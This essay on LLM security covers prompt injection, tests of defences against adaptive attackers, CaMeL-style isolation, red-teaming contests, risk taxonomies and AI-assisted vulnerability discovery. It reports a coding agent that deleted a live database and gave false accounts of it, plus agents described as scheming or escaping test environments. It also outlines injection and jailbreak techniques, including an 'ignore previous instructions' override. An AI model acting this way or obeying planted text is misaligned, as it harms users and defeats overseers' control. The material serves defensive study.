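By December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was worried about the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous because many experienced web security people assumed the two flaws were alike and could therefore expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions differently from data, but inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

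David C preferred an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he called LLMs "inherently confusable" and concluded that an LLM may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also endorsed a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The company's assistant would lose access to the shared drive while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has no access to it.

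Willison and David C disagree less than the NCSC's title suggests. In April 2023 Willison had added a note to his original post saying that the SQL-style remedy was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models. David C was mainly warning readers who hear "injection" and expect a patch. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. He feared that companies were repeating this pattern as they built LLMs into their products.

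His point about tokens shows that the design of an LLM gives no guarantee against injection, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model would fail. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources. A model might learn to do this so reliably that attackers rarely succeed. It was hard to tell whether that had happened, because researchers mostly tested defences with old attacks.

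### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original tests, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of the defences, but those tests often used fixed lists of attacks that the designers could prepare for. The new tests assumed an attacker who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power. A program proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

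Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Two that word or mark the prompt more carefully had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but now let through more than 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate programs that scan for attacks, three failed over 90% of the time and the other failed 71% of the time. Another defence, which runs each task a second time with a harmless request and looks for suspicious similarities, failed 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

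These figures don't mean that a stranger's email will hijack an assistant nine times out of ten. In the tests against scanners, the search program could see how confident the scanner was, which a stranger normally can't. Nasr and colleagues were also testing whether a defence could be beaten at all, rather than how much effort it took, and they still thought scanners worth having against careless attackers. But a patient attacker may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it. The results count most against the earlier claims of near-perfect protection.

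### CaMeL

All 12 defences are meant to make a model resist an attack or to detect the attack. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich assumed that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and in 2025 they proposed CaMeL, which limits what happens next. CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) sketched in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

Suppose a manager tells the email assistant to send Anna the price list, using the address in her last email. A "privileged" model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, find the address, fetch the file and send it. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so text hidden in the email can't make it open or send anything, and the privileged model never sees that text.

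Willison's design still had a flaw. Planted text couldn't change the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Anna's. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL fixes this. Ordinary software without an LLM runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is labeled untrusted. Before sending, the software checks a policy, which might allow mail to known addresses but require the manager's approval for any others.

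Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give an exact version of the labelling. They rank sources from most to least trusted, as trusted text, the user, outside content and the output of the quarantined model. A value *z* computed from *x* and *y* gets the less trusted of their two ranks:

rank(*z*) = max(rank(*x*), rank(*y*))

An address taken from a stranger's email therefore stays suspect however many steps it passes through. Labels that list who may read a file could also stop an unplanned leak. If the price list's label didn't include the supplier, the software would block the assistant from sending the list to the supplier, even if the assistant was only trying to get a signature by Friday.

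Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, said that the design seemed "like an important advance". Its designers cautioned that prompt injection was "not fully solved". Planted text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong price or a false summary. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. People who get too many requests for approval start agreeing to everything.

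An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that users often fail to refuse dangerous actions when asked for permission. Willison reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A version of CaMeL that often falls back on asking the user would give much less protection than its design suggests.

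CaMeL was still a research subject in late 2026. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had argued that its plans, written in a restricted form of Python, were hard to analyse in advance. CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a task can run for a long time before a policy stops it. In September 2026, the CaMeLoT team responded by checking every path through the plan before the agent acts. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and tries to write a better plan. The check can also reject safe plans, because it considers some paths that would never occur in practice.

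In June 2026 OpenAI had already released a cruder version of the idea, Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the external requests the chatbot can make. Planted text can still mislead the chatbot, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone because it made the product less useful.

### Training models to resist

If training could make a model reliably ignore instructions from untrusted sources, the model could keep its tools and access. Like alignment research, this approach tries to change what a model does rather than what it can access.

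Models did improve. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be

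1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 38% in ten attempts and over 99% in a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the chance of success, so a low success rate per attempt can be misleading when an attacker can keep trying. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its newer Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

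OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) makes the strongest case for training. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it, so each side faced a steadily better opponent. In one set of tests against the older GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. It also took over an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

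This partly answers Nasr and colleagues, who had argued that the protection from training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't last, and that in image recognition the only training that had worked was the kind that kept generating new attacks. GPT-Red did that on a large scale. But the 0.05% figure was measured against the same attacker that helped train the model, and it covers only direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported higher failure rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an email assistant.

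Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then tested the copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being easy to break. At worst, the copy trained on the larger set failed in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers think the more productive tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. They got better results by rewarding the discovery of new techniques and training the model to check each action against the user's request. Even then, attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of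 the same 40 tasks.

Security people were mostly unpersuaded that summer. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes lists of common software flaws, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

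Anthropic was more confident. In August it made "auto mode" the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode an automated check decides whether the agent may act, so the user doesn't have to approve each step. One Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". An outside company had tried 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models.

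Willison said that he would love to believe it, but wanted more independent confirmation. His caution was reasonable, because a system that failed once in a thousand attempts would get through 720 without a failure almost half the time, and a real attacker would search for an attack that works.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got Claude Code to download an archive and run ordinary-looking code, which set off a malicious program hidden in the archive. His success rate of 60 to 80% came from three or four successes in five runs of each version, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the successes show that the attack works. In some runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

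Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated this attack as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction. Claude had misjudged what a normal-looking piece of code would do on that machine, rather than followed instructions planted by the attacker. A model that ignored every instruction from a stranger could still make that mistake. Willison agreed with Rehberger that people should run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and keep their passwords and keys out of it.

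## How conferences, standards bodies and flaw reporting took up LLMs

Willison could reclassify Rehberger's attack by editing a blog post. People who run bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws), public registers of flaws and lists of top risks have a harder job, because they need to agree on what counts before anyone files a report, and in 2023 they had very little to base that decision on.

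### DEF CON 2023

The first big public test of LLMs took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a "red teaming" contest with White House backing, which here meant trying to get bad output from chatbots. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible.

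Participants tried to make a model get a sum wrong, invent an ocean, claim to be sentient or say that one group of people was worth less than another. Only a few challenges resembled a break-in, such as obtaining a hidden credit card number or administrator rights at a made-up company. The designers had based the contest on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so many of the failures they scored had nothing to do with confidentiality, integrity or availability.

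The judges didn't always agree on what counted as a failure. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought this was a remark about the usefulness of a job. Another judge, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, thought the model had ranked some people above others.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the results for 2,702 submissions. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions showing faulty maths and 61% of those showing invented geography, but only 20% of those meant to make a chatbot excuse human rights abuses. More than half of the submissions on the card number and the administrator rights succeeded. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, the trick that had fooled GPT-3 a year earlier, failed all 580 times.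 A question with a false premise worked much better. When someone asked how being the world's biggest iron producer affected Qatar's economy, a chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots go wrong, because participants submitted only the conversations they thought would score. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some of the models were research models with little safety training, while others were products with extra filters, and the published data didn't identify the developer. The 580 failures came from people typing directly to a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about attacks that plant text in an email for someone else's assistant to read.

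The best tricks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, which was the contest's most awkward finding for security people. A model tended to agree with anyone who sounded like an authority, so a user with no bad intentions could accidentally lead it to a false answer. Counting only failures that needed an attacker would have excluded much of what the contest found.

### DEF CON 2024 and the flaw report

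CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) described the following year's event as "less flashy and more procedural". The 495 participants examined only OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a second model that screened out harmful requests and answers. They filed 200 reports. A panel drawn mainly from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and awarded $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

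*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains why the organisers asked for "flaws" rather than vulnerabilities. It describes two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing rulings that a chatbot had made up. The clients and the courts were harmed, although nobody had attacked the chatbots. It was also unclear whether the chatbots had failed at the expected rate or had a deeper problem. The organisers therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design".

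No one can show a violation of that intent until someone has stated it. The institute wrote a model card, which describes a model's purpose and performance, and deliberately overstated what OLMo could do. Participants then had to show that a failure was significant, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the card.

Most early reports contained a single prompt that had produced something harmful. The L0pht hackers would have considered that a fine exploit, but the panel sent most of these reports back. Suppose that, according to the model card, the filter stops 98% of harmful requests. One request that gets through doesn't contradict that figure, because about two in every hundred are expected to. If 30 out of 100 requests of the same kind get through, the card is wrong.

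This annoyed people who were used to proving a point with one working attack. The panel then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, and participants began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying for those. One security engineer, frustrated by both decisions, learned to build a case for systematic failures and earned $2,350.

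Another participant noticed that the card implied OLMo could give legal advice, and showed that some of its advice was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues think this makes a repeat of the lawyers' mistake much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since few chatbot users read the documentation and the model itself had not changed. The approach also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because fewer flaws then count as violations. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could instead list the permitted uses and prohibit all others, though they expect the best answer to combine the two methods.

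The panel also discovered that some of the jailbreaks succeeded because of a setting. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants could not see this, and they reported as flaws in the model problems that came partly from how the two models were connected.

### What each classification covers

While DEF CON's organisers worked out how to report failures, other groups sorted them into types. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* (2023) traces the best-known list to Steve Wilson, who wrote the first draft alone over a weekend in spring 2023 because he could find no comprehensive guide. Nearly 500 experts proposed 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten for version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) published that October. The list ranks weaknesses in applications,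 and its main readers are the developers who build them.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, created its ATLAS database of attacks on AI systems before ChatGPT came out. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, and groups known techniques by tactic, such as getting in or taking data out. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025, sorts attacks by when in a model's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals include damaging availability, integrity and privacy. NIST added "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions on a model's output and so covers jailbreaks.

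If planted text made the email assistant forward the price list, a developer using the OWASP list would find the attack under "prompt injection" and the missing approval step under "excessive agency". Someone using ATLAS would record the steps from planting the text to extracting the file. In NIST's terms, the attack would be an indirect prompt injection that compromised privacy.

But if the assistant sent the list only to get a signature by Friday, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy don't apply, because both begin with an attacker. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* similarly argued in 2024 that accidents often arise from a weakness that matches neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP entry. OWASP's entry on excessive agency is an exception, because it covers damage from an LLM's unexpected or ambiguous output as well as from manipulated output. It can therefore describe the case without anyone having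 to determine why the assistant sent the list.

### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP issued a new edition in November 2024, dated 2025, and another in August 2026. The table uses the 2026 names. Its last two columns come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by the security testing company Citadelo.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
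| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
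| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Many of the changes in the 2025 edition followed what companies were building. OWASP (2024) added an entry on vectors and embeddings, which applications use to find relevant documents for a model, and expanded the one on excessive agency because more developers were letting LLMs act with less supervision.

The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data as well as votes. The project collected 7,714 records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and software sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote carried three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection came first in the vote but twelfth in the incident data, so it would have dropped off the list if incidents alone had counted.

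RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) reports how closely the two rankings matched, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the experts and the incidents may agree moderately or no better than chance. RockCyber also puts the number of experts surveyed at roughly 29, a small number for a list that OWASP credits to hundreds of contributors.

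In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so few clean exploits reach a public database. RockCyber thinks the databases were built to count something else. Either could be right, but OWASP is treating a low count as a sign of danger when a high count would presumably have been one too, a weakness Florêncio and colleagues would recognise from their work on FUD. Comparing companies that defend against injection with companies that don't would be a better test.

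Misinformation, by contrast, was ranked low by voters but turned up often in the incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The voters may have underrated it because most of them work on problems involving attackers, and a model can give a confident wrong answer without one.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but that people now accepted it as unavoidable. The 2026 edition accordingly advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit what it can access. Similar advice had already appeared in the October 2023 edition, which warned that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM" and recommended least privilege and treating the model as an untrusted user.

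Larry Maccherone, the founder of a software company, objects to the emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He has a point about approval steps, since the people who design them can't anticipate everything an agent will do. But someone still has to decide which repairs the system may make, and that is hard to do without some kind of limit.

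### Rogue agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate top ten for agents. Many of its entries, such as those on stolen credentials, poisoned components and unexpected code execution, would be familiar to anyone who had secured ordinary software. The tenth, "Rogue Agents", is more unusual. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces it by saying that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". *OWASP ASI10*, by the security company PointGuard AI, includes "goal drift and scheming" among the patterns it covers, meaning agents that seem compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. Alignment researchers had used these terms for years before they appeared in guidance for software developers.

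People can use the entry without accepting the alignment researchers' explanation, though. PointGuard says the entry covers how an agent behaves after it has diverged, even if an outside attack started the divergence. Snyk's *Rogue agents* defines them as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function, which includes both agents hijacked by an outsider and agents that went wrong on their own.

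Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks "are not theoretical". They name a real case for six of them, but none for the abuse of agents' credentials and privileges, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Their case for rogue agents is the "Replit meltdown" of 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and gave false accounts of what it had done. But an agent that made a mistake and then explained it wrongly would leave much the same record as one that was hiding something.

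### Black Hat and the money

Black Hat, a more corporate conference, takes place in Las Vegas just before DEF CON. AI was already prominent there in August 2023, when Maria Markstedter devoted the opening keynote to it and DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Geller (2026), in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference*, wrote that at Black Hat 2026 it was hard to overhear a conversation about anything else. People were talking about models that had broken out of their test environments, including the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July, and about open models from China. This is a reporter's impression, but it suggests that AI had gone from a topic on the programme to a worry that most attendees shared. In March 2026, San Francisco had hosted [un]prompted, a new conference devoted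 to AI security.

AI security was attracting money as well as concern. In SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), guest columnist Jason English described "million-dollar booths for overfunded agentic security startups" at Black Hat. He also found useful products there and reported that AI was still not replacing security experts.

OWASP's LLM project has taken money from the same industry since November 2024, when it announced 11 sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Lakera and Snyk. It added four more in September 2026, in an announcement that also promoted a directory of AI security products (OWASP, 2026). Scott Clinton, one of the project's leaders, had said that sponsorship would help keep its work "open and neutral". Sponsors benefit when a risk gets an official name and number. Several sell protection against prompt injection, which ranks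 first because of the vote rather than the incidents.

There is no evidence that sponsors influenced that vote. The list's main advice, to take tools and permissions away from agents, doesn't favour sponsors much because a company can follow it without buying anything.

### Why LLM flaws fit badly into CVE

Security people track flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public register that numbers each flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one. An entry normally describes one flaw in specific versions of a product. Users look up the number, check whether their version is affected and install the fix.

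Some LLM flaws fit the CVE system well enough. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, an attack in which a planted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft gave it a CVE number and fixed it on its own servers. But the entry covers a flaw in Copilot, while the underlying weakness, prompt injection, exists in many products and has no version number. According to RockCyber, there is often no patch to ship and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

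Flaws can also be hard to reproduce. LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can work on one try and fail on the next, as Rehberger found with Claude Code. A company can also update a model on its servers at any time. Someone who can't repeat an attack a month later may not know whether the company fixed the flaw, the company changed the model for another reason, or the attack failed by chance.

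The usual severity score, CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), runs from 0 to 10. Scorers consider factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. They can rate the attack's complexity as low or high, but CVSS has no field for how often the attack works. Someone typing prompts by hand would be unlikely to find a jailbreak that succeeds once in a thousand tries, but a program could find it in an afternoon. The damage also depends on what the model is connected to. The same injection might produce a silly sentence in a translation app but leak a price list through an email assistant.

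In 2023 Wilson, one of OWASP's leaders, told Infosecurity Magazine that CVE and CVSS still suited the traditional weaknesses in LLM applications. His colleague John Sotiropoulos thought CVE would have to change to cover attacks written in ordinary language. OWASP has since begun work on a separate scoring system for AI.

### One reporting system or two

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending the security field's reporting practices to all kinds of AI flaws. Researchers would file a standard report and follow agreed rules. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept much more than security bugs, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

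*Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns against treating all incidents alike. In one of its examples of an accident, a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and the authorities fined an unrelated driver. People dealing with an accident like this need to know who was harmed and how. For an attack, they also need to know how easily someone could repeat it, which other products share the weakness and how many attackers already know about it. If few do, publishing the details before there is a fix could make things worse. Security people get frustrated when reporting forms leave these questions out, but requiring an attack analysis for every injury caused by a robot would make the important facts about the injury harder to find.

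The article proposes less separation than its title implies. It allows a parallel process for security incidents, but it also suggests keeping one common form with extra fields for attacks. That is compatible with what Longpre and colleagues want.

Fully separating safety reports from security reports would be harder to defend, because the same flaw can cause both accidents and attacks. Once people hear about the traffic camera's error, anyone can trigger it deliberately by printing a neighbour's number plate on a shirt. The person filing the report often doesn't know which kind of incident it was, and the company whose assistant forwarded the price list couldn't tell from its mail log. If it had to choose between a safety form and a security form, it would be guessing, and a wrong guess could send the report to people who wouldn't think to look for the planted email.

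## The view that AI changes who can attack and how fast

Any system for reporting flaws needs people with time to read the reports. In 2025 curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had a security team of seven, most of whom worked on it part-time. The team received a flood of worthless reports written with AI and, within a year, a flood of good ones.

Changes like this persuaded many security experts that LLMs could now find flaws, and increasingly exploit them, well enough that attackers would need less skill, time and money. Hutchins disagreed because he saw few criminals using LLMs this way, but supporters base their view mainly on what the models can do.

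### Daniel Stenberg's bug reports

Daniel Stenberg has led curl since the 1990s and estimates that it has thirty billion installations. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) recalled how his blog posts had moved from complaints about "AI slop", his term for reports that a chatbot had largely made up, to a "high quality chaos" that began around March 2026.

In his first complaint, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) was sure that people could eventually use AI to find security problems, but as of January 2024 he had "yet to find good examples". By May 2025 he had lost patience. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) quotes him as saying that curl was "effectively being DDoSed". He was comparing the reports to attacks that flood a server with requests until it stops working.

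That July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that 20% of the year's reports were slop and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability reported.

A month later, on 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent him the first accurate report that seemed to come from AI. In September Joshua Rogers, a researcher using an AI tool called ZeroPath, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. The list surprised Stenberg because the curl team already ran several conventional code analysers and fixed everything they reported. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) explains that the older tools can check only the code in a particular build, while the new ones read all of curl's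 code. One of the new tools found that curl's code for telnet, an old way of logging in to remote computers, broke telnet's rules. He called the tools an evolution rather than a revolution, but added that he might be speaking too early.

Low-quality AI-generated reports kept coming, so curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026. Its bug bounty had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) declared in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop was over. Ending the payments probably helped, since people could no longer make money by submitting chatbot output, but it can't explain why good reports multiplied. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day without offering a reward, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg considered the reports better than ever. His wife was worried about his working hours. In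 July the maintainers refused to take any vulnerability reports, which he described as possibly their best decision in a long while.

In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described an email from a new Anthropic scanning service that listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created a vulnerability. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had published nine in all of 2025, according to Stenberg's review of that year.

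The rise from nine to 81 reflects more people searching as well as better models, and almost all of the flaws were minor. Stenberg said in May that he had seen AI report more flaws of known kinds, but no new kind. Attackers can still exploit a known kind of flaw just as well as a new one.

### Ptacek's argument

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (30 March 2026), Ptacek (2026) predicted that within months people would do much of the important work in his old field, maybe most of it, by pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

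Ptacek starts by describing vulnerability research as 20% computer science and 80% jigsaw puzzle. A researcher follows an outsider's input through a program, looking for a place where it could trigger a known type of error, then works out whether an attacker could reach that place and exploit the error.

In his view, models already have the knowledge the puzzle requires, because they have learned from vast amounts of source code and from the published descriptions of every known type of flaw. They can also check whether they have succeeded, because an exploit either works or doesn't. An agent can therefore keep trying without supervision or boredom.

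His economic premise is that a shortage of experts had protected most software. The few people who could do this work concentrated on browsers and phones, where an exploit brought the most money and prestige, and hardly anyone skilled looked at printers, routers or hospital systems. Suppose that a working exploit is worth *V* to an attacker, that the search has a probability *p* of finding one, and that it costs *C*. The search pays only if

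*pV* > *C*

If an exploit for a hospital's printers would bring in $20,000 and the chance of finding one is a half, nobody will pay an expert $50,000 to look. If an agent can do the search for $500, it becomes profitable on average. Ptacek expects this cost, *C*, to fall sharply for every kind of target at once, including equipment that someone can repair only by driving to it and pressing a button.

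Much of Ptacek's confidence came from talking to Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini ran a short script that went through a project's files and gave Claude the same prompt for each one, saying it was in a hacking contest and asking for an exploitable vulnerability. Because each run started from a different file, the model took different paths through the code. Carlini then gave each report back to Claude and asked it to check that the flaw was exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of this process at almost 100%. The process found a serious SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system.

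In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had reported the larger result behind this, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The set-up they described gave Claude a little more than the script did. It had a simulated computer with debugging tools and fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until something breaks), but no special instructions for using them. The team looked for memory corruption, in which a program writes data where it shouldn't, because a crash usually reveals it. Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates. Human researchers then validated the flaws, and outside experts joined them as the number grew.

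One flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Its programmers had assumed that compressing an image always makes it smaller. Claude found that an attacker could fill the compression table, which would make the output larger than the original and overflow the space set aside for it. A fuzzer could run every line of that code without producing the sequence that triggers the overflow.

The 500 flaws are strong evidence that the model could find real problems in well-tested software, but weaker evidence for Ptacek's forecast about attacks. The team had chosen a type of flaw that is easy to confirm, and causing a crash is often much easier than taking over a machine. They also described only three of the flaws in detail, as a reader complained under Bruce Schneier's post *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026). Firefox provided a better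 check, because its maker, Mozilla, could judge the findings. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Ptacek spent a week trying his argument on veteran researchers, and none disagreed with its direction. One, at a large vendor, expected modern software's layers of protection to keep exploits difficult to write even after flaws became easy to find. Another thought agents would reproduce documented techniques but might not manage the many that experts have never written down.

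Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, also accepted the direction of the change but questioned its speed. A couple of years earlier, Jericho had asked ChatGPT to find simple web flaws in a project. ChatGPT invented every flaw it reported, including some in files that didn't exist. Jericho concluded that good results required considerable training on specialised data, which doesn't fit Carlini's experiment with an ordinary commercial model. But Jericho made a good point against the researcher at the large vendor. Layers of protection around a browser do nothing for a company whose website has an SQL injection flaw that exposes its customer database.

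A flaw in curl shows how far apart discovery and exploitation can be. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's scanner and reported it in September 2026, and Stenberg brought the next curl release forward because of it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). During some uploads, curl kept using memory after freeing it. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and get curl to run the data as a program.

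To do that, an attacker would need a victim who uploaded about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker would also have to know the victim's processor type, fit the malicious code into about 23 bytes, and get the victim's computer to allocate memory in exactly the right order, which varies from system to system. Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash. Because the conditions were hard to meet, the curl team gave the flaw only its second-highest severity rating.

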